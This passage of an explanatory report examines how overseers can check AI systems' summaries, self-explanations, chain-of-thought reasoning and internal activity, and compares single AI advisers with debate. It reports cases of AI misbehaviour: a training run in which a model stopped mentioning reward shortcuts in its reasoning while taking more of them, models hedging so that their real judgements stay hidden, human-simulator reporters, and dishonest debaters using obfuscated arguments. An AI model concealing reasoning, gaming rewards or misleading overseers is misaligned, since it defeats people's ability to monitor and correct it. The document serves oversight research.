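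Software that scores accuracy automatically could help to rank the three models, but its scores agreed poorly with the experts' judgements of individual summaries. An overseer has to judge individual summaries, so the software did not replace the students.

### What a model concludes when someone asks it directly

A summary can fit its source and still hide what the model would conclude from it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, measured this by asking models whether anyone had already studied an idea, a question researchers often ask AI systems. Forty test questions came from highly rated papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and the models could search only earlier literature. Reviewers had accepted the work as new, so the right answer was always no.

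Six leading systems each answered twice, in separate sessions, using the same retrieved papers. In one session they gave an ordinary answer to a researcher who was about to start a project. In the other they had to reply YES (studied) or NO (not studied) and give a probability. Two AI models then labelled each ordinary answer as studied, hedged or open. An answer counted as open only if it said nobody had studied the question and its description of earlier work was consistent with that.

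The reporting gap is the difference between how often a model judges correctly when asked directly and how often it says so plainly in an ordinary answer. In Zyskind's notation, J is the direct judgement and C is the label of the ordinary answer:

reporting gap = 100 × [Pr(J = NO) − Pr(C = open)]

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions (98%) to be unstudied, but said so plainly in 3 of its 40 ordinary answers (8%). The gap is 36 questions, or 90 percentage points.

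| System | Judged unstudied when asked directly | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer | Reporting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

A model can have a small gap and still be unreliable. Sonnet and Opus had the same gap, but Opus was wrong about more than a fifth of the questions when asked directly. Reports of the gap should therefore include the accuracy of the direct judgements.

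In their ordinary answers, the systems mostly hedged about whether someone had already studied the question, and rarely claimed that someone had. Asked whether a model could use a handful of people's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share, GPT-6 Sol began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." Asked for a direct judgement, it answered NO and put the probability of earlier study at 30%. The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings with much more data on each user. But in a separate test with questions that earlier papers did answer, the systems said so plainly 88–100% of the time.

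Peters and Chin-Yee's models overstated results, whereas the ordinary answers in Zyskind's tests hedged too much about the model's own conclusion. One reason seems to be that the models overstated how closely other people's papers had answered the same questions. Of 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering one of the 40 questions, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. In another test, when Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of answers that hedged fell from 61% to 33%.

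More capable models tended to have larger gaps. Across 22 models that received identical papers, a public index of capability correlated at 0.81 with the gap and at 0.65 with the accuracy of direct judgements. More accurate judgements could explain part of the larger gap, because they increase it by definition. But the more capable models also gave fewer plain answers on the 40 questions (a correlation of −0.75). An organisation that upgrades its model could therefore get better judgements but less clear explanations of them.

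Nearly all the questions concerned machine learning. Nobody seems to have measured the gap for the judgements that most overseers need, such as whether code is ready to deploy. If the gap exists there too, a manager might read that a program is "largely ready, with some remaining considerations" when the model would have answered NO if asked directly.

### Building the explanation from the judgement

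Zyskind's correction is an answer template that opens with the model's direct judgement. It then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, using the model's separate check of that paper, and lists the other papers as related work. The template raised Astra's rate of plain reporting from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same lists of papers, the average rate rose from 52% to 92%.

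Telling the model to begin with its judgement raised the average only from 52% to 63%, because the later descriptions of earlier work still made the question sound partly answered. Rewording the request helped much more. When Zyskind asked which published studies had addressed the question and what they found, plain reporting on 30 open questions from another set rose from 3% to 80% for Astra and from 47% to 90% for Sonnet, almost as much as with the template. The worst wording tested was "Is this research question novel?", which produced gaps of 98 and 82 points.

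An answer rebuilt from the AI's judgement keeps any mistake in that judgement. With shared papers, Fable's rebuilt answers were right on 82% of the questions, the same as its direct judgements, and the other 18% were clearly wrong instead of vaguely wrong. That may be worse for an overseer who would have taken the vagueness as a reason to ask someone else.

It is also unclear how much the correction changes what readers do, because the only readers tested were other AI models. When an answer plainly called the question open, these models advised a researcher to explain what was new about a project 23% of the time, compared with 84% when it did not. But they recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers, so the hedging did limited damage. After the correction, the rate of advice to explain fell only slightly for one pair of reader models, from 52% to 49%, but fell from 70%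 to 39% for another pair. A test with people is still needed to find out whether they understand the rebuilt answers better.

### Why a direct answer might still be what the overseer wants to hear

Asking a model directly helps only if its answer reflects what it has worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it might not. In its example, a model guards a diamond by searching for actions that it predicts will keep the diamond visible on camera. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some of those would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. To predict that image, the model must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a reporter, an added part of the model that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

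They can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence, and two different kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A direct translator puts what the model represents into words, while a human simulator predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe. Their answers match as long as people judge correctly, so training on these questions doesn't determine which one results. When the camera fools people, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

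Rewarding answers that people approve of creates the same problem, because people approve of what they believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model that delights its questioner by blaming every problem on the questioner's outgroup. A human simulator would be particularly bad for overseers with misconceptions, because it would confirm their mistakes, including those the AI had caused. The AI's explanation left the board member picturing rigid pipes, so if the board member asked how soon the pressure responds to the pump, the AI would answer "almost at once", as anyone with that picture would conclude.

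The main reply is that honest reporting may be easier to learn. A model that makes good predictions already has some understanding of the situation, and Christiano and colleagues agree that the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into words. A human simulator also has to work out how people reason. But if the model's concepts differ greatly from ours, translating them could be harder than imitating a person, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists such mismatches among the things that make the problem especially hard. Some proposed fixes look for signs that a reporter is predicting people's answers, but according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, training could produce a disguised simulator that shows no such signs.

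Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on a system's behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training might still work most of the time, and the theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find information in a model's internal activity about what is true. It proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, in the hope that the model will then answer as if to an ideal evaluator.

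Zyskind's results give the reply some support, because the models usually gave the right judgement when asked a plain YES-or-NO question. But those models had the relevant papers to read, and a person could have reached the same answer from them. A human simulator would easily pass Zyskind's comparison, because it would give the overseer the same wrong answer both times. So if a model's explanation agrees with its direct judgement, that shows only that the explanation doesn't conceal the judgement. It would take another kind of test to find out whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

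### Running the checks, and what they cost

Nobody has tested the two checks together, but the studies suggest how to combine them:

1. Mark the sentences in the summary that the decision depends on, and find the passage behind each one in the source. This takes only reading time, and the reader needn't be a specialist if the source is legible.
2. Compare each sentence with its passage. Look for a missing population, comparison or duration, a lost quantity, a shift to the present tense and a new recommendation, and put the limits back. Joseph and colleagues paid their medical students €12 an hour, so if one summary took 20 minutes it would cost €4. A senior specialist would cost far more.
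3. List whatever the summary added, and check it against a second source or with someone who knows the subject. This is usually the most expensive step for a single summary.
4. In a new session, give the model the same evidence without the summary, and ask the overseer's question in a form that it must answer with YES or NO and a probability. This costs one more request to the model.
5. If the ordinary explanation is vaguer than the direct judgement, or disagrees with it, have the model check each cited source separately and rebuild the explanation with the judgement first. This costs about one request per source. Full texts are worth the extra reading, since using them instead of abstracts raised Astra's plain reporting from 62% to 92%.
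6. Before relying on direct judgements, test the model on questions with known answers that it cannot have seen in training. Include some that the overseer would probably get wrong, such as how soon the pressure responds, because a model that merely imitates the overseer will fail those. Specialists have to write the questions, and someone has to repeat the test with every new model. Even 40 questions give only a rough figure: Sonnet's 68% for plain reporting could plausibly have been anywhere from 52% to 82%.

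An overseer can do the first, second and fourth steps for every routine approval because they take little effort. The last step, like the audit of an analogy, is worth a specialist's time only when many decisions will depend on it.

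## Comparing an explanation with how the AI system works

Even when an AI system states its judgement plainly, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced that judgement. This often matters little for a single decision, because the overseer mainly needs to know whether the answer is right. It matters more when someone approves a system that will decide cases nobody has seen yet. A hospital board, for example, can't review every speed change a pump controller will make, so it has to predict how the controller will behave, usually from an explanation.

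### A simple model that stands in for a complex one

One way to explain a complex model is to build a simple one that gives nearly the same outputs, such as a short list of if-then rules, and show people the simple one. The fidelity of this stand-in is the share of inputs on which the two models agree:

fidelity = 1 − Pr(stand-in's output ≠ complex model's output)

This counts every disagreement equally, however much depends on it. Suppose the hospital also buys a model that decides when to call a nurse to a patient with a heart pump. It sounds an alarm when the patient's blood pressure is low, but because of a fault in its training it stays silent for anyone with a pacemaker. The stand-in has a single rule, which is to sound the alarm when the pressure is low. The hospital compares the two on 1,000 readings (the model and the numbers are invented):

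| Patient and pressure | Readings | Complex model | Stand-in | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pacemaker, normal | 750 | Silent | Silent | 750 |
| No pacemaker, low | 150 | Alarm | Alarm | 150 |
| Pacemaker, normal | 50 | Silent | Silent | 50 |
| Pacemaker, low | 50 | Silent | Alarm | 0 |

The stand-in rule and the complex model agree on 950 of the 1,000 readings, so the rule's fidelity is 95%. A board member shown the rule and that figure would probably be satisfied. But the complex model missed 50 of the 200 readings that called for a nurse, all from patients with pacemakers. The overall figure doesn't show whether the disagreements are random or concentrated in one group of patients, so the board should ask for fidelity by group and by type of case. In this example, fidelity is 100% for patients without a pacemaker, 50% for patients with one, and zero for patients with a pacemaker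 and low pressure.

An explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead overseers. Suppose every patient with a pacemaker happens to be in ward 4. The rule "sound the alarm when the pressure is low, except in ward 4" would match the complex model on all 1,000 readings but leave out pacemakers. A board member might assume that ward 4 has its own alarms. The rule would stop matching if the hospital moved a patient with a pacemaker to another ward.

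Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use the same construction to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. In their proof, two features always have the same value, so a stand-in that uses the permitted feature exactly matches a complex model that uses the forbidden one. They also show that a misleading stand-in with high fidelity exists under much looser conditions. The permitted features need only roughly reconstruct the forbidden one, as a person's postcode may reveal their race, and simple rules must be able to capture the result.

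### How leaving out a feature changed people's trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people who know the subject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

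The researchers built a model that used the unwanted features, race and gender, and ignored the two wanted ones, along with three high-fidelity stand-ins for it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the stand-ins and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
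| A stand-in with race, gender and both wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| A stand-in with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| A stand-in with both wanted features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The stand-ins differed in fidelity by less than two percentage points, so no one would have noticed the problem from a fidelity score. The researchers had told all the students beforehand that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but this did not help. The students' written reasons confirmed that they mostly looked for race and gender.

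Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to put down to chance. However, the researchers designed two of the stand-ins to mislead, so the experiment shows that a selective explanation can mislead people but doesn't show how often ordinary explanations do.

Six other students could explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to show that this works, but the idea is sensible, because an overseer who lists the features they would object to and asks how the output changes with each depends less on what the explainer chose to include.

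### When the AI explains itself

Language models usually explain themselves in words. These explanations don't produce outputs to compare with the model's, so people can't simply count how often the two agree. People can also easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. For example, an AI system that had copied its pump rule from a water-pump controller might say that it weighed the patient's pressure against the strain on the heart. That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

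Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that language models' explanations of themselves are faithful:

- A model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, and has no separate access to what went on inside it.
- Asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the model may be explaining a different decision from the one it would otherwise have made.
- Models tend to agree with the people they talk to and sometimes invent things, so they can give a coherent justification for a wrong answer.

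These arguments come from an opinion paper, which doesn't measure how often explanations are unfaithful. Measuring that is difficult. The usual test removes the part of the input that the explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. If a model says it rated a film review as positive because of the word "delightful", the tester deletes the word. But Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may give different answers to the same input at different times, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also keep its answer after the tester has deleted every word that expresses a feeling, because it relies on what it already knows. An unchanged answer counts against an explanation that cited those words, but a changed answer is only weak support for one unless the tester has repeated the original input enough times to know how much the answers vary on their own.

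An organisation that buys an AI system can rarely run such tests well. It can more easily check whether an explanation helps people predict what the system will do.

### Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the system

Simulatability is how well a person who has read an explanation can predict what the system will do on new inputs. The test has five steps:

1. Put a question to the system, and record its answer and its explanation.
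2. Write follow-up questions that change the original in some way. Record the system's answers, but keep them hidden.
3. Show a person the original question and answer, and have them predict the system's answer to each follow-up. They should predict what the system will answer, even if they think it will be wrong.
4. Show them the explanation and have them predict again.
5. Subtract the share of correct predictions in step 3 from the share in step 4. The difference is the gain from the explanation.

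For the pump controller, the original question might be whether it raises the speed when the pressure is below target, and a follow-up might be whether it still does so when the pressure is below target but already rising. The faulty controller does. A board member who had read that it "adapts to the patient" would probably predict that it doesn't, while one who had read that it checks only whether the pressure is below target would predict correctly.

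In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations by GPT-4, an older model, helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. They used 50 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each question had seven follow-ups, each written in a different way. The volunteers predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers correctly without the explanation and 63.4% with it. Random guessing would have given about 50%.

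The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy hardly improved. They made about 15 more correct predictions in 700, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. Such a rise in confidence without much gain in accuracy would be a problem in an overseer. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, because no group predicted twice without an explanation.

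Hong and Roth also had two AI models make the predictions, with and without explanations from GPT-4 and two other models. The explanations improved the weaker predictor's results by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger predictor already did fairly well without them, so it had less room to improve.

These gains are much larger than the volunteers', but the AI judges first had to decide whether they could infer the answer, while people always had to guess. Some of the AI judges' gain may therefore come from attempting more predictions. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both guessed at random. A team should test whether an explanation helps its overseers on people similar to those overseers, because an AI judge could give far too favourable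 a result.

### Why an unfaithful explanation can help, and when it stops helping

Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations were faithful, and an unfaithful explanation can still improve predictions. In one case, GPT-4 mentioned in its explanation that a US programme provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A volunteer inferred that few students are guaranteed a lunch, and used this to predict the next answer. GPT-4 may have reached its first answer in some other way, perhaps by recalling a similar question. The prediction will still be right as long as GPT-4 treats the programme consistently. The rule about ward 4 likewise predicts the alarm because the stated reason and the real one happen to occur together.

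Herrewijnen and colleagues maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict where people have tested the explanation's predictions, but right for new conditions, where the stated reason and the system's actual reason may lead to different answers. An explanation can also make people's predictions worse. A volunteer who was asked how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers noticed that its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer and can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

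The result of the test also depends on how somebody writes the follow-ups. The volunteers' accuracy varied far more between types of follow-up than it did with the explanation:

| How the follow-up was made | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding relevant facts to the question | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replacing the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
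| Denying something the question assumed | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Changing a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |

An explanation adds little when a follow-up question barely differs from the original, because people can predict the same answer again without it. It also doesn't help them predict the answer when the follow-up changes a condition that the explanation never mentions. For example, one volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" and could not tell what GPT-4 would answer once a condition had changed.

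The explanation's effect on the AI judges also depended on the follow-up questions. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, reading its explanation made the judges less likely to predict that it would give the same answer again. The drop was 20 to 30 percentage points on follow-ups written by language models, but at most 15 points on the others. A supplier could therefore make an explanation look useful or useless by choosing the questions.

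For this reason, whoever runs the test should base the follow-ups on the decisions that the overseer will face, and include cases that separate features which usually occur together. For the alarm model, such a case would be a patient who has a pacemaker but is outside ward 4. For each type of follow-up, the results should include both the accuracy without the explanation and the gain from adding it.

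### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model can use this text to reach its answer, which it can't do with an explanation written afterwards. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that Google DeepMind's safety team thinks the chain of thought is informative when a task is too hard to solve without writing, because the steps then have to contain information that the model relied on. On easy tasks, the team argues, the model doesn't need the written steps, and they are often unfaithful. The team's experiments supported this argument, but the argument doesn't show that a person can understand the information in the steps. In practice, models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned from text that people wrote.

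A team can check whether a model needs its written reasoning by giving it a set of similar tasks and telling it to answer without writing any steps. If it does as well as before, it doesn't need the written steps for such tasks, and they may not be how it reaches its answers. Nobody seems to have tested this check as a tool for overseers.

The check will probably find more such tasks as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests of models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

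Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

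In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the affected model to stop mentioning them. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so its percentages don't show how often a released model hides a shortcut. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. An organisation choosing a system can ask whether the developer has the same policy.

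Models may be able to control their reasoning without anyone having noticed. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew that at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

In late 2026, an overseer should take written reasoning seriously when it reveals a problem and give it much less weight when it doesn't. If the model writes that it copied the pump rule from a water controller, the overseer has good reason to stop and investigate, but the model could also have copied the rule without mentioning it. Shah and Farquhar report that showing reasoning to people who were checking facts could make them trust the AI too much, so more reasoning isn't always better for a non-expert.

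### Translating a model's internal activity into words

If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers can try to read it from the models' internal computations. A language model processes text in layers, each producing long lists of numbers, and some tools translate these numbers into words. Lindsey reports that this translation is proving workable and that Anthropic is using it to build monitors for the models it runs. Anthropic's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defense.

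One of these tools, the Jacobian lens, shows some of the difficulties. It estimates how small changes in a layer's numbers would affect the model's later output, and uses this to find words for the concepts the layer represents. The estimate is an average over many positions in many texts, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to spoil it. Their improved version groups similar activity, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, although Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

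A translation of internal activity is an explanation too, so it can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers can check it on problems where they know which intermediate steps the model has to take. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model would usually have to identify France first. But most of what a model does has no known correct translation to compare against. Filtering out words that look out of place is also risky, because one of them may reveal a fault.

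The output would also be of little direct use to a board member, because someone has to interpret a list of words from the middle of a computation, and that interpretation is another simplification that could mislead. For now, specialists can use these tools to decide where to look more closely. Suppose a language model decided when to call a nurse, and the word "pacemaker" kept appearing inside the model but never in its explanations. The hospital would then have a reason to test the model separately on patients with pacemakers, though it should do so even if the word never appeared.

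## Choosing between one AI adviser and two that disagree

The checks described so far rely on people to find what an explanation hides. A second AI system could do part of that work by arguing against the first. Several experiments have compared giving overseers one adviser with giving them two that disagree.

### How each arrangement works

Researchers usually test them on questions with two possible answers, only one of which is right, and call the overseer a judge. For the invented pump controller, the question might be whether it is safe to raise the speed again half a second after the last increase. (It isn't, because the vessels are still stretching.) In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one of the answers:

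1. Chance decides which answer the adviser must defend, so it defends the wrong one about half the time.
2. The adviser makes its case and the judge asks questions. This continues for a fixed number of rounds, often three.
3. The judge chooses an answer and states how confident they are.

Open consultancy changes only the first step, letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. This is much closer to ordinary use, where an AI system gives the answer it has reached and then explains it.

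In debate, two advisers, usually copies of the same model, must defend opposite answers. In most of the experiments below, both write at the same time in each round and have read only the earlier rounds. The judge reads both sides, can sometimes question them, and then chooses an answer.

### What an opponent can expose

A lone adviser can defend the faulty rule by talking about household pipes and never mentioning stretching. In a debate, its opponent can win by bringing up stretching, which the board member would not have thought to ask about. Supporters of debate hope this holds generally, because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

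Akbir Khan, who has run debate experiments, argues that debate works because people can compare the two sides. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of three equals a fraction of two whole numbers, which is false, and another that it doesn't. A non-mathematician who read only one of these arguments might well accept it, but someone who read both would have to choose between them.

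However, an opponent only needs to win the debate, and can do so without correcting the board member's misconception. If the pump's manufacturer recommends waiting ten seconds between changes of speed, the opponent can cite that recommendation without mentioning that vessels stretch. The board member would then reject the faulty rule but still think of vessels as rigid pipes.

### When both sides share the same picture

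Two copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge. If training has rewarded them for persuading non-experts, both may also stick to the pipe comparison because the judge finds it easy. They would then argue about how fast the pressure responds in rigid pipes, and the wrong side would probably win. No experiment seems to have tested this directly, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers indirect support. It found that AI judges' errors on logic puzzles came mostly from adopting the framing of the adviser that had proposed the answer.

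An opponent that knows the truth may still be unable to get it across. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, which describes experiments with human debaters and judges, points out that experts often know things for reasons a layperson can't follow. A physiologist may be sure from experience that the pressure lags, but proving it to an accountant one checkable step at a time could take a very long argument.

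Barnes and Christiano also found that a dishonest debater could mislead while making only true claims. For example, narrow vessels resist flow and a blockage raises the pressure behind it, but together these claims suggest that vessels behave like pipes in every respect. The researchers' format made debaters pick one claim to dispute, so they added a question to each round about which answer the claims really support. An organisation that sets up a debate should likewise let the opponent challenge what an explanation implies as well as what it states.

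### When the flaw is hidden in a long argument

Debate has a more general weakness, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which a few steps are wrong and neither side knows which ones. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes and is extremely hard to factor. A mathematical test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so an honest debater can know that it has some. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

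1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could identify the false claim for every X could find a factor by trying one X after another.

A judge could learn to distrust this trick, because showing that a number isn't prime is much easier than factoring it. But Barnes and Christiano could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones. To defend a wrong answer, the debater chooses a supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true, argues as if it were true, and then repeats the process. If the claims are independent, ten of them will all be true only about one time in a thousand ((½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). The opponent can reply only that some step is probably wrong, and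 a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

Spot checks don't help much. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a format in which the second debater estimates how likely each step is to be true, and so doesn't have to find the false one. The paper supports this with a proof about idealised debaters, but the proof doesn't show that a person could judge such a debate. The difficulty of finding a false step matters most to overseers of long pieces of work, such as a large program or a mathematical proof. The experiments with human judges described below used short debates about single questions, so they provide little evidence about it.

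### The early experiments

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. These arguments did not help people who had not read the whole text to choose correctly. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without any arguments.

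Longer debates did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. The debaters were either people or AI systems. With people, who were the more skilled debaters, judges did better in debates and worse in consultancies. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that many errors in that experiment's human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

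*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. According to Quanta Magazine, AI judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters had learned to be persuasive, compared with 54% in tests without a debate. Human judges reached 88%.

Later in 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks with AI judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little better than letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. This suggests that debate had helped earlier judges mainly by bringing them evidence from a text they could not read. An overseer who has the source document could get some of that benefit by checking a summary against it.

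Judges may also gain more from hearing both sides than from the exchange between them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separated the two effects by including a double consultancy, in which an AI judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other:

| Arrangement | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions |
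|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Adding the other side accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easy questions, and more than half of it on the hard ones.

### Debates about COVID-19

In all these experiments the judges started with little idea of the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views, and asked them to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The AI advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite relevant sources. The judges recorded an answer, went through three rounds of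 either debate or consultancy, and answered again. They completed 448 sessions of each kind, and a session took about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

After a debate, the judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better. The paper reports a 15-point advantage for debate among people with mainstream views, but only about seven points come from debate making them more accurate. The rest is mostly from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

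The consultancy results are most informative when split by whether the consultant was right:

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

A consultant arguing for a wrong answer persuaded about half of the judges who were initially right to change their answer. Judges started out right in about 61% of sessions, whether the consultant was correct or not. They ended up right in 84% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with an incorrect one.

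This is good evidence that an opponent protects people from a persuasive but wrong adviser. It is weaker evidence about misconceptions, because the sceptics' general beliefs about the pandemic did not lead them to many more wrong conclusions about these claims. They began almost as accurate as everyone else (62.0% compared with 64.2% in the debate sessions).

### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

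In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published a larger set of experiments with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debater and consultant. They covered ten developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supercomputers. Each person dealt with one topic:

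1. They chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or have not managed to build aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
2. They chose between two specific statements. In this example, the true one was that a US ban in the 1970s held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that the United States had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.
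3. They read a three-round debate between the two specific statements. The debater with the false one had to argue in line with the false general statement too.
4. They chose between the specific statements again.

In the debate group of 92 people, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen people changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong. In the consultancy group of 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people corrected and 18 misled. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

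The debate group started ten points behind, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people. Two more groups read debates and answered again before discussing them with others, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Of all 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 157 (48%) were right before and 190 (59%) were right after. About ten points is therefore probably a better estimate of the gain than 16.

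Discussing the debate in a group barely changed people's accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after), although their confidence rose again. Majority votes combining three people's individual answers were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. If several people oversee a decision, collecting their verdicts separately may work better than holding a meeting.

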